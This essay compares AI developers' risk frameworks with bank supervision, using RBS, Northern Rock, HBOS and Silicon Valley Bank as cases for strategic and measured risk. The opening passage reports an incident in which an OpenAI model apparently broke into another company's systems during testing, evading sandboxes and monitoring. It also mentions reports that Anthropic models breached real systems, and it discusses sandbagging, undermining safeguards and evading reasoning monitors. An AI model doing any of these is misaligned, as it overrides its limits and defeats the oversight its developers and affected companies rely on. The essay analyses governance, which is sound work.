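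Google's misuse categories don't cover the break-in, because there was no threat actor. Its closest threshold is for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it can understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, and its misalignment threshold applies only to systems that could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. One break-in at another company would probably not show that a model could do this, though it would be evidence about the model's capabilities. Under SB-53, the conduct fits two categories, cyberattack without oversight and evasion of control, but the damage was presumably far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

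If a criminal gang instead directs the same model, step by step, into the same systems, the danger moves to the misuse group at Google and to cyber offence in OpenAI's Governance Framework. SB-53's definition may no longer cover it, since the gang is arguably supplying the human oversight. The tracked category in the Preparedness Framework stays the same, and Anthropic still has no threshold for the danger.

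OpenAI had foreseen something close to the real incident. In its Cybersecurity entry, it warns that a model with long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. But autonomy itself had only research status. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that before the incident the company concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability. Research status may not have caused this gap, since a tracked category might have had the same one, but describing the danger in a framework was not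 enough to get the relevant runs monitored.

Another OpenAI model, Astra, shows what a tracked category with a threshold can do. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework calls for the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI added monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra workloads paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. Around the same time it stopped reinforcement-learning training on models meant for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI later designated Astra the first model at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The Hugging Face breach happened in the same weeks and added to the pressure, so the threshold doesn't fully explain the pauses,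 but the stricter rules specific to Astra followed from the finding about its capability.

### Weak entries and missing ones

Anthropic's policy sets no level of hacking ability at which the company must reconsider its safeguards, even though Axios reports that the company found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic says it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy and research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. The company may therefore still work on cyber risks outside this policy.

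Most of the lists include nuclear weapons, but with little detail. The Preparedness Framework treats them as a research category, and the planned response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI's Governance Framework gives two reasons for going slowly. Building a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get, and much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so no company can fully study the problem on its own. The upper CBRN tiers in that document accordingly describe only biological and chemical threats.

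Google has two CBRN thresholds. A model reaches the higher one if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help "in reference scenarios" to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The lower one covers less serious harm. Neither distinguishes a pathogen from a nuclear device, although the obstacles to each are very different. The only weapons named in Anthropic's thresholds are chemical and biological. Anthropic also lists "weapons development" among the fields where automated research could upset the balance of power, but for now it assesses only AI research.

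Manipulation is the clearest example of a danger that is on OpenAI's legal list but not on its own. The first Preparedness Framework had a persuasion category, and the second dropped it, a change that *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, laments. The Governance Framework has a manipulation category because the EU code does. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories but not yet for manipulation, where it says its approach is still at an early stage. It expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand, since an influence campaign can only be detected once someone runs one.

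Google has gone somewhat further and written a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that would reasonably result in severe harm. Google also calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, arguing that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can build defences.

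Every list includes loss of control, but the entries describe quite different things. The Preparedness Framework divides it among four research categories: the two on sandbagging and undermining safeguards, one on long-range autonomy, and one on a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources. The Governance Framework has a single category with three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably avoid detection even when monitors read its written reasoning. At the third tier, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and no monitoring can reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of AI self-improvement.

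Waiting for the third tier would be unwise because, by definition, the company could no longer trust its monitoring. Google's threshold applies earlier, as soon as Google "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control. It triggers periodic assessments that include Google's internal use. The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas a threshold based on demonstrated ability would put it on whoever suspects a problem.

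### When AI speeds up AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because capabilities might then improve faster than anyone could test them. That would make the risks in every other category harder to manage. But the companies set the threshold at different levels.

| Company | Threshold for pace | Threshold for automation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | A generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A research-scientist agent that outperforms humans |
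| Anthropic | Double the rate of progress expected without large AI contributions, and double the fastest such rate on record | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost |
| Google | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI | A model could do the work of any team improving AI at Google, at about the same cost |

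For OpenAI and Anthropic, a model reaches the threshold if it meets the description in either column. Google treats the two columns as separate thresholds and recommends stronger security for the second. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

Doubling the rate of progress is a bigger change than it sounds, because progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold:

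Baseline year = 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement

Year at double the rate = 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement

Even so, a company whose pace of progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for pace, which requires five times the 2024 rate. This comparison is rough because the two thresholds use different baselines.

The thresholds in the first column classify a consequence. A company can see whether its research has sped up, but it can't easily tell how much of the change is due to AI and how much to extra staff and chips. Anthropic requires only that it be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It rewrote this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledges that it has been hard to apply. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was helping enormously but overall progress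 was steady because other sources of progress were shrinking. Its reason was that the trend might well continue without accelerating.

On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. In a securities filing the next day, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

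Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. It is not obvious how that requirement applies when the company has crossed the threshold but none of its released models has. OCC examiners, by contrast, record a bank's present risk and its likely direction separately.

### How much harm counts

A harm floor is the minimum harm a danger must threaten to be listed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its floor at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the floor high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. California's floor is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI's monetary floor is at least a hundred times higher.

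If someone used an AI model to attack a hospital network, killing 300 people and causing $5 billion in damage, the attack would be well above the Californian floor and well below OpenAI's. A large harm made up of many small ones can fall below both. If fraudsters used a model to take $200 from each of 10 million people, the $2 billion total would be too small for OpenAI's floor, and if each theft counted as a separate incident, none would come close to the Californian one.

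The floors also count different kinds of harm. OpenAI counts economic damage, which would include the trade lost if a cyberattack stopped card payments across a country for a week. California counts property damage or loss, and such an attack might destroy very little property.

Anthropic defines catastrophic risk without a number, as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It handles the numerical definitions in laws like SB-53 in separate documents. Its closest equivalent to a figure is its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. However, a confidential draft of its proposals to Congress would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked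 only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Google's thresholds refer to harm at "severe scale", again without a number. This year Google added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. So far it has one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, but none for cyberattacks or manipulation.

OpenAI's two documents set very different floors, but for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers of the Governance Framework repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. A lower floor would seem to call for lower thresholds, since a model needs less ability to help kill 60 people than to help kill thousands. The Governance Framework does add a first tier below these two, but for weapons that tier covers help that is little better than a search engine, or minor help to experts.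 The High thresholds may already have been low enough to catch attacks that kill dozens. If they weren't, OpenAI has adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe while still testing for a much larger one.

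## Choosing what goes on the list: the case of strategic risk

None of the AI lists has an entry for a company's own plans, such as how quickly it releases models or how it responds when a rival gets ahead. Bankers would call this strategic risk. The Basel Committee left it out of the capital formulas. Three British bank failures help show whether leaving strategy unexamined matters.

### Why the Basel Committee left it out

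A large bank misdirects payments every week, so it can count its errors and estimate next year's. It might buy a foreign competitor once in a decade, and each purchase differs from the last. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had bought NatWest, a British rival, and integrated it well. An estimate from the bank's own record would have made another big takeover look fairly safe. That record did reassure RBS's supervisors in 2007, according to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). (The FSA, or Financial Services Authority, supervised British banks until 2013.)

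Strategic losses do eventually appear in a bank's accounts. For 2008, RBS wrote off £30.1 billion of goodwill, the price paid for businesses beyond the fair value of their net assets. But that figure came after the bank had failed, and it doesn't show whether the loss came from a bad decision or bad luck.

The Committee gave operational risk a capital requirement when few banks could measure it, so difficulty of measurement can't fully explain why strategic risk was excluded. Power, drawing on the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas, argues that a definition of operational risk also depends partly on whom it is sensible to blame. A bank can sensibly hold its head of information security responsible for a system failure, but not for bad marketing, an uncompetitive product or a change in tax law. Those are the chief executive's problems. The definition therefore covers roughly what middle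 managers are responsible for, which leaves out strategy.

A wider definition would have taken operational risk outside any existing department, with what one commentator quoted by Power calls "lots of stepping on toes". The Committee's definition still covers some mistakes by senior managers, such as the failure of oversight that Power also sees in the unauthorised trading at Barings and Daiwa. In effect, it includes poor control by senior managers but not poor planning.

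This makes some sense as a way to assign work inside a bank. But the chief executive is the person least likely to report their own plan as a hazard. Someone else has to ask about it, and under the Basel rules that was the supervisor's job, through Pillar 2.

### Northern Rock's funding

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, raised most of its money from financial markets rather than from savers. Those markets seized up in August 2007, and in September Northern Rock's depositors began the first retail run on a British bank since Victorian times, according to the House of Commons *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* (2008). The committee called the directors "the principal authors" of the bank's difficulties and described their business model as reckless.

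The FSA had looked at Northern Rock early in 2006. Its risk panel decided that the bank merited the lightest supervision available and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. According to the FSA's internal audit, quoted in Moore's *The blame game* (2008), supervisors did not have to give such panels any "developed financial analysis". Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reports that three of the FSA's more than 2,000 staff were permanently assigned to the bank, although other teams visited. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, told members of parliament that the three-year gap was inadequate. One of them asked why the FSA had done nothing if it had known for two years that the bank's business model was "extreme".

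The internal audit covered supervision from January 2005 to August 2007 and found four main failings. According to the FSA's statement, carried by Mondo Visione, the first was that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers rigorously enough about the weakness of the business model as markets changed. The others were poor oversight by the FSA's own managers, too few staff assigned to the bank, and poor use of information the FSA already had. People at the FSA had therefore noticed the danger without anyone being responsible for pursuing it.

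The FSA's Board cautioned that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome (StrategicRISK, *We cannot remove all risk from the system, says CEO Hector Sants*). The Northern Rock case could also be classified under liquidity, a risk that was already on supervisors' lists but that the FSA had chosen to treat as a low priority. A supervisor who took liquidity seriously might have found the same problem without a strategic category. Northern Rock is therefore only moderate evidence for a separate strategic category.

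### RBS buys ABN AMRO

RBS is a better test because the danger came from one identifiable decision. In April 2007 RBS told the FSA that it meant to lead a group of banks in a bid for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The takeover would be the largest cross-border bank takeover ever. ABN AMRO did not have to help, and the confidential information it supplied amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS concentrated its checks on possible cost savings.

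RBS needed €22.6 billion in cash and raised €12.3 billion through debt due within a year. It expected the deal to reduce its core capital ratio from 5.07% to 4.65%, but the ratio fell to about 4%. On 7 October 2008, less than a year after completing the purchase, RBS could no longer fund itself and depended on emergency loans from the Bank of England. The government then put in £45.5 billion of capital.

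Before RBS and its partners published their formal offer on 20 July 2007, the FSA mostly examined the legal structure of the bid and its own impartiality, since Barclays was bidding for the same bank. It made hardly any assessment of the underlying risks. The FSA explains that British law did not require its approval, that it had no method for assessing large takeovers, and that its philosophy left strategy and major business decisions to the firm's own managers and board. It concludes, "Clearly this was a significant mistake." Under its approach, questioning a bank's overall strategy was not even part of a supervisor's role.

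The FSA's own Board paid just as little attention. Between January 2006 and July 2007 it discussed 61 major topics, one of which concerned the soundness of banks. The managing director responsible for large banks reported 229 items to the Board. Two were about the bids for ABN AMRO, and both dealt with how the FSA and the Dutch central bank would divide their responsibilities. The Dutch central bank believed that when RBS sent it answers through the FSA, the FSA was adding its own knowledge to them. The FSA's reviewers found no sign that the FSA had done this or knew that anyone expected it to.

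That summer, the same supervisors looked much harder at another of RBS's strategic decisions, a commodities joint venture with the American company Sempra Energy, because it took RBS into a new line of business. More information was also available, since it was a private sale. The venture was too small to matter to RBS's balance sheet. The FSA's staff were evidently able to question a business decision, but they reacted to an unfamiliar activity and missed the enormous scale of a familiar one.

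In September and October 2007, with markets in trouble, the FSA's chairman and chief executive asked for a thorough review of the takeover. In three memos, the FSA concluded that RBS would still meet its capital requirement and would run short of cash only in an extreme scenario, such as being unable to renew most of its overnight borrowing. The FSA considered this "very unlikely", but it happened a year later. Examining the plan wasn't enough, because the examination used the same weak capital rules and optimistic scenarios as the rest of the FSA's supervision.

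The takeover explains only part of the failure. RBS already had thin capital and relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and the FSA thinks it would have had significant problems even without the takeover. In 2007 and 2008 RBS lost £11 billion on assets that it moved into a special unit, and about two-thirds of that came from its own business rather than the bank it took over. Those losses could also be called strategic, since RBS had decided in June 2006 to expand aggressively in complex repackaged debt, but a definition broad enough to include them would cover nearly every bank failure, which is a weakness of the category.

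The FSA's lawyers found no realistic case against anyone for the takeover, although Power's argument implies that the chief executive would be left to take the blame. The FSA could punish a bad commercial judgement only if the process behind it was clearly deficient or nobody could call the judgement reasonable. RBS's process looked sound on paper, with the Board meeting seven times about the bid, a committee under the chairman meeting twelve times, and a unanimous vote. Strategic risk therefore had no capital formula and no examiner's question, and the regulator could not punish anyone for it afterwards.

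### HBOS and a reassuring capital ratio

HBOS, a large mortgage and business lender, needed government capital in October 2008 and merged into Lloyds. The FSA's successors, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, published their account of the failure in November 2015. They blamed the directors and senior managers for a strategy of pursuing market share and growth, which left the bank with too much commercial property lending at the top of the market and too much short-term funding. They also found that the FSA had not adequately considered the risks from HBOS's strategy and business model. It had focused on other work, including the new Basel rules and the fair treatment of customers, and had trusted the bank's managers too readily.

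In mid-2007 HBOS reported a tier 1 capital ratio (the main measure of loss-absorbing funds at the time) of 8.0%. Barclays, which did not need the government's capital in October 2008, reported 7.7%. Ranking the two banks by capital, the measured category, would have wrongly made HBOS look safer. The FSA rated none of the largest British banks as high risk until May 2008.

### Whether listing it would have helped

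The Basel Committee's definition of operational risk can't have caused the ABN AMRO mistake directly, because RBS moved to the Basel II rules on 1 January 2008, eleven weeks after the purchase. The Committee's exclusion of strategic risk and the FSA's deference probably both came from the belief that strategy is management's business.

A better formula might also have made a strategic category unnecessary in this case. The FSA's reviewers applied the stricter Basel III definitions to RBS and calculated a common equity ratio of about 2% at the end of 2007, against a minimum of 4.5%. They concluded that RBS could not have launched the bid under those rules. This is a serious argument for fixing the measured categories first, but it depends on hindsight, because supervisors around the world then believed the existing formula was sophisticated.

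American experience is also discouraging. The OCC has had strategic risk on its list since 1996. In 2006 Wachovia, whose main bank the OCC supervised, bought Golden West, a big Californian mortgage lender, for roughly $25 billion. Losses on Golden West's loans helped force Wachovia into an emergency sale two years later. American regulators had to approve the Golden West purchase, whereas the FSA had no such power over RBS's bid. They also had far more staff. In 2005 the FSA's chairman assured the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the FSA supervised its largest banks with only a fraction of the staff that American regulators used.

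One bad takeover doesn't show that the category was useless. Examiners may have talked other banks out of worse plans, but their work is confidential, so outsiders wouldn't know. Economists identified five groups among Federal Reserve examiners' findings, and none was about strategy, though this is only indirect evidence because the Federal Reserve doesn't use the OCC's list. As recently as 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after growing very fast on deposits that customers could withdraw at once. At most, the American category gave examiners permission to ask about strategy. The FSA's staff lacked even that permission, but having it did not reliably lead American examiners to act.

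### Business model analysis

European supervisors have since made the question compulsory. The European Banking Authority's December 2014 guidelines divide a bank's regular review into four parts: business model, governance, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity and funding. To assess the business model, the supervisor works out where the bank's profits come from and which assumptions its plans depend on. It judges whether the bank can earn acceptable returns over the next year and over at least three years, then gives the business model a score that counts towards the overall assessment. The European Central Bank, which took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, uses the same four parts.

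The Basel Committee's 2024 revision of the *Core Principles* called for supervisors everywhere to assess whether banks' business models are sustainable, but left each bank's board responsible for designing its strategy.

Such an analysis would probably have helped with Northern Rock. According to The CFO, the FSA's auditors thought financial analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's business model. But there is little evidence that the European version has prevented failures. Its effect is hard to isolate because it arrived alongside much higher capital requirements and the first international liquidity rules. European supervisors also spent much of the following decade worrying about banks that earned too little, whereas RBS, HBOS and Northern Rock had all looked profitable and grown quickly.

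The FSA's later handling of takeovers offers a somewhat more concrete example. When a firm proposed a large foreign acquisition in 2010, the FSA set up a team of specialists early, scheduled three internal decision points, questioned the firm's directors and imposed a higher capital requirement to reflect the risk. Supervisors acted on a strategic decision before it was final, but the case doesn't show that they judged it correctly.

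In business model analysis, supervisors mainly assess whether a firm will keep making money. An AI developer's plan could easily be profitable and still be dangerous to everyone else, so under a strategic-risk category for AI, supervisors would need to assess whether the developer's safeguards can keep up with its plan.

### Developers' plans and the entry test

A developer's main strategic decisions are how soon to release a model, how large a model to train next and how to respond to rivals. OpenAI publishes an entry test for its tracked categories, which is the set of conditions a risk must meet to be put on the list. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable with the tools of about 2021), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

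Suppose OpenAI applied this test to a rushed release schedule. The danger is plausible, since a team that runs out of time may miss a dangerous ability, and it is as severe as whatever the team misses. But it fails the measurability condition, which requires tests of a model's capabilities, because a release schedule isn't a capability. OpenAI's test thus excludes strategic risk for much the same reason as the Basel formulas did.

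Release speed nevertheless affects how companies test. OpenAI notes that it can now release better models more often than ever, and concludes that it needs automated evaluations that keep up with this pace, supplemented by slower expert studies. This approach takes the schedule as given and fits the tests to it, which may be sensible engineering. In October 2024, Anthropic instead lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval made teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. At both companies the schedule conflicts with the quality of testing, and neither framework has a category for that conflict.

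### What OpenAI may do when a rival is careless

OpenAI's framework addresses rivals in one place. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

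Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. Anyone planning an attack would presumably use the rival's model. OpenAI could cut its own figure to 90%, or even 70%, and argue that the overall risk had hardly changed. Once a careless rival exists, the condition about overall risk becomes easy to meet, and the promise to stay above 60% becomes the real constraint on OpenAI.

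If every developer adopted the same clause, each could gradually lower its safeguards to just above those of the weakest developer. The clause also sets no deadline for restoring the safeguards if the rival improves. The public admission does offer protection, because it lets outsiders object. But the clause considers only how a rival's behaviour affects the world's level of risk, and not how the rivalry might distort OpenAI's own judgement about whether the conditions hold. A strategic-risk category would cover that danger.

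### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic has made competition much more central to its policy. In the May 2025 version, it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with two sets of measures, those it plans to take regardless of what other developers do and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

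The old commitment always had an exception. GovAI explains that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself in advance with no way out. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead, whereas the old one started with strong future safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them.

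The two columns show how far Anthropic's own plans are from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a novel biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones and apply them to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security at roughly "SL4", a standard meant to stop even states from stealing a model. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. Of the company frameworks described here, Anthropic's comes closest to a written statement of strategic risk, because it shows what the company thinks safety requires and how much of that it is prepared to do under competition.

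Anthropic has extra duties if it decides that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models. It must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to seek regulation. If other developers' models are a major part of the justification, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the Board, must approve the report. These requirements are useful, but Anthropic itself decides when they apply, and a board can discuss a bad plan at length and still approve it, as RBS's did over nineteen meetings.

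Anthropic also promises to delay a model that could automate its research if the company has a clear lead but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The promise doesn't cover what is probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case.

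thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. GovAI worries that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report admitting high risk while the company deploys anyway will not get the same reaction. On balance it still prefers the new policy. A company that kept the pledge and planned to use the exception would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. That seems right as far as honesty goes. The admission would be worth more with a supervisor on the other side to act on it, since one company can't solve a problem that it attributes to all of them.

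### Can a supervisor judge a plan without running the company?

The FSA had respectable reasons for leaving strategy alone. Managers know their business better than supervisors do, and a supervisor who approves a plan shares the blame if it fails. Good and bad plans can look alike beforehand. Barclays bid for ABN AMRO with access to the same confidential information as RBS, lost the contest and survived October 2008 without government capital. The FSA accepts that RBS's Board might have gone ahead even with full information. An AI supervisor would have less experience to draw on than the FSA had, and by delaying one developer it might allow a worse one to take the lead.

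In most industries, shareholders bear the loss from a failed takeover and can sack the directors. When a large bank fails, taxpayers and people who lose their jobs in the resulting recession also bear the loss, so the FSA argues that the public is entitled to a say in such decisions. The argument is stronger for an AI developer whose mistake could kill people who never used its product.

A supervisor can also set conditions on a firm's plan while leaving the choice of plan to the firm. The FSA could have told RBS to raise more capital before bidding for ABN AMRO, and let RBS decide whether the deal was still worth the price. A supervisor of AI companies could similarly require a developer to finish a set of tests, extend its monitoring or improve its security before starting a larger training run, and let the developer decide what to build. This part of the reply is weaker for AI than for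 banks, because there is no agreed measure of how much testing is enough.

In either case, the supervisor has to ask before the company commits itself. The FSA's reviewers thought the time to intervene was before the offer of 20 July 2007. After that, an intervention would have signalled alarm about RBS's finances and might have started a run. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published or lost to theft.

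### Questions for a developer

A strategic-risk category would require a supervisor to put questions like these to the people who run the company, and to put them again whenever the plan changes substantially:

1. Which release dates have you promised to customers or investors, and which safety tests would you shorten to meet them?
2. How much larger is your next training run than your last, and which safeguards must work before it starts?
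3. Could you pay your bills if you had to hold back your next model for six months? (Northern Rock's plan worked only as long as nothing interrupted its funding.)
4. If a rival released an equally capable model tomorrow with weaker safeguards, which of yours would you keep, and how would you check what the rival had really done?
5. Where do your plans fall short of what you think the whole industry should do, and what would it cost you to close the gap alone?
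6. Who has reviewed the plan without standing to gain from it? RBS took advice on ABN AMRO from brokers who would receive about five-sixths of their fee only if the deal went through.
7. Which scenario did you leave out because you thought it very unlikely, and what would happen to your safeguards if it occurred?

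## Choosing which risks get a measured threshold

Strategic risk is hard to quantify, so a supervisor who adds it to a list will have to rely on examiners' judgement. For many other risks, the supervisor can choose to use a formula or threshold instead.

A formula or threshold holds the attention of the people who have to meet it, whether or not an examiner visits that year. But they spend some of that attention improving the number without reducing the risk. For example, an American bank that labels a bond "held to maturity" can keep it in the accounts at roughly what it cost, however far the market price falls. One study cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* found that banks moved $900 billion of securities under that label in 2022, as interest rates rose, and so avoided $175 billion of losses. Another found that banks were 15% more likely to use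 the label if their capital rules counted unrealised losses on their other bonds.

Examiners who rely on judgement look most closely where they expect trouble. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means they look less closely at a firm they already think is sound, and are less likely to find out if it isn't. This happened at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed on 10 March 2023.

### Silicon Valley Bank's bonds

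SVB served technology start-ups and their investors, who had far more money to deposit than they wanted to borrow. It put much of the difference into long-dated bonds, mostly mortgage bonds backed by the US government or its agencies. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure in April 2023, and the figures below come from one chapter, the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. (They cover the parent group, which was almost entirely the bank.)

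| End of 2022 | SVB | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Securities as a share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Held-to-maturity bonds as a share of securities | 78% | 42% |
| Uninsured deposits as a share of deposits | 94% | 41% |
| Common equity capital ratio | 12% | 10% |

The bonds were very unlikely to default. The danger was a rise in interest rates. Suppose a bank pays 100 for a ten-year bond that pays 2 a year. If new bonds then start to pay 5%, nobody will give 100 for the old one. Buyers will discount each future payment at 5%:

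Value = 2/1.05 + 2/1.05² + … + 2/1.05⁹ + 102/1.05¹⁰ = 76.8

The bank still gets all its money back if it can wait ten years, but if its depositors want their money next week, it has lost 23.

For a whole portfolio, bankers use duration, which is roughly the percentage by which the value falls when rates rise by one percentage point. SVB's held-to-maturity bonds had a duration of 6.2 years, and the shares in the table imply that the bank carried them at about $91 billion:

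Loss for each point = 6.2% × 91 billion = $5.6 billion

SVB's common equity was $13.7 billion, so a rise of about two and a half points would produce losses on these bonds as large as all of it. (This is a rough estimate, partly because the duration of mortgage bonds itself changes as rates move.)

SVB's capital ratio made it look safer than its peers, but none of these losses affected the ratio, because Pillar 1 leaves this risk out and the accounts carried most of the bonds at cost. SVB had also opted out of counting unrealised losses on the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

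### What the examiners knew

CAMELS does cover interest-rate risk, under sensitivity to market risk (the S), and examiners rated SVB "satisfactory" on that component every year from 2017 until the bank failed.

SVB measured its interest-rate risk in two ways. The first estimated how a change in rates would affect the coming year's interest income, and it led SVB to expect a gain if rates rose. The second estimated the effect on the long-run value of everything the bank owned and owed, and SVB had exceeded its own limit on this measure on and off since 2017. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept included only the first measure. In April 2022, managers dealt with a breach of the long-run limit by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the modelled risk without changing the bank's bonds or depositors.

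Examiners saw the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They raised their concerns in written advisories or spoken remarks, or not at all, instead of issuing formal findings, which the bank would have had to fix. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, one examiner had two or three weeks to cover interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio, in some cases together with liquidity and model risk. A larger team took over in 2021 but put off a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 so that it could examine governance and liquidity first. The Federal Reserve partly blames the lack of interest-rate risk regulations and the satisfactory rating, since examiners plan their work around areas with poor ratings.

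Examiners issued their first formal finding on interest-rate risk in November 2022, after SVB's model had predicted rising income while actual income fell. They decided to downgrade the bank's rating, but it failed before they sent the letter.

Supervisors' usual way of classifying deposits also made SVB's funding look stable. They commonly looked at the ratio of "core" deposits to assets. Core deposits exclude large time deposits and brokered deposits, but they included SVB's big business accounts. Hsu, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre, reasonably treats this as a case of outdated categories, but supervisors already had the right distinction, between insured and uninsured deposits. Banks reported how much of their deposits was uninsured, and in November 2021, sixteen months before the run, examiners told SVB in a formal finding that its recent inflows were mostly uninsured. This hardly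 changed SVB's rating.

| What examiners rated | Last rating they issued | What they had found before the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and controls | Deficient | Ineffective board oversight, risk management and internal audit |
| Liquidity | Satisfactory | Six faults, including weak stress tests and too little attention to types of depositor |
| Capital | Satisfactory (the top grade) | Unreliable interest-rate simulations |
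| Sensitivity to market risk | Satisfactory | Repeated breaches of SVB's own long-run limit |

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after. In 2008, Washington Mutual's depositors had withdrawn $19 billion over 16 days.

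### Would a measured threshold have helped?

SVB failed even though the category existed and examiners had the relevant numbers. The bank already measured its interest-rate risk and had a limit for it, but when it went over the limit, the only response was that managers changed the model. The failure therefore doesn't show that interest-rate risk simply needed a number.

A stricter capital rule might not have helped much either. Under the rules for large banks before 2019, SVB would probably have had to count unrealised losses on the bonds it held as available for sale. The Federal Reserve estimates that this would have cut its common equity ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% it needed to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses. The rules would still have excluded its larger unrealised losses on held-to-maturity bonds.

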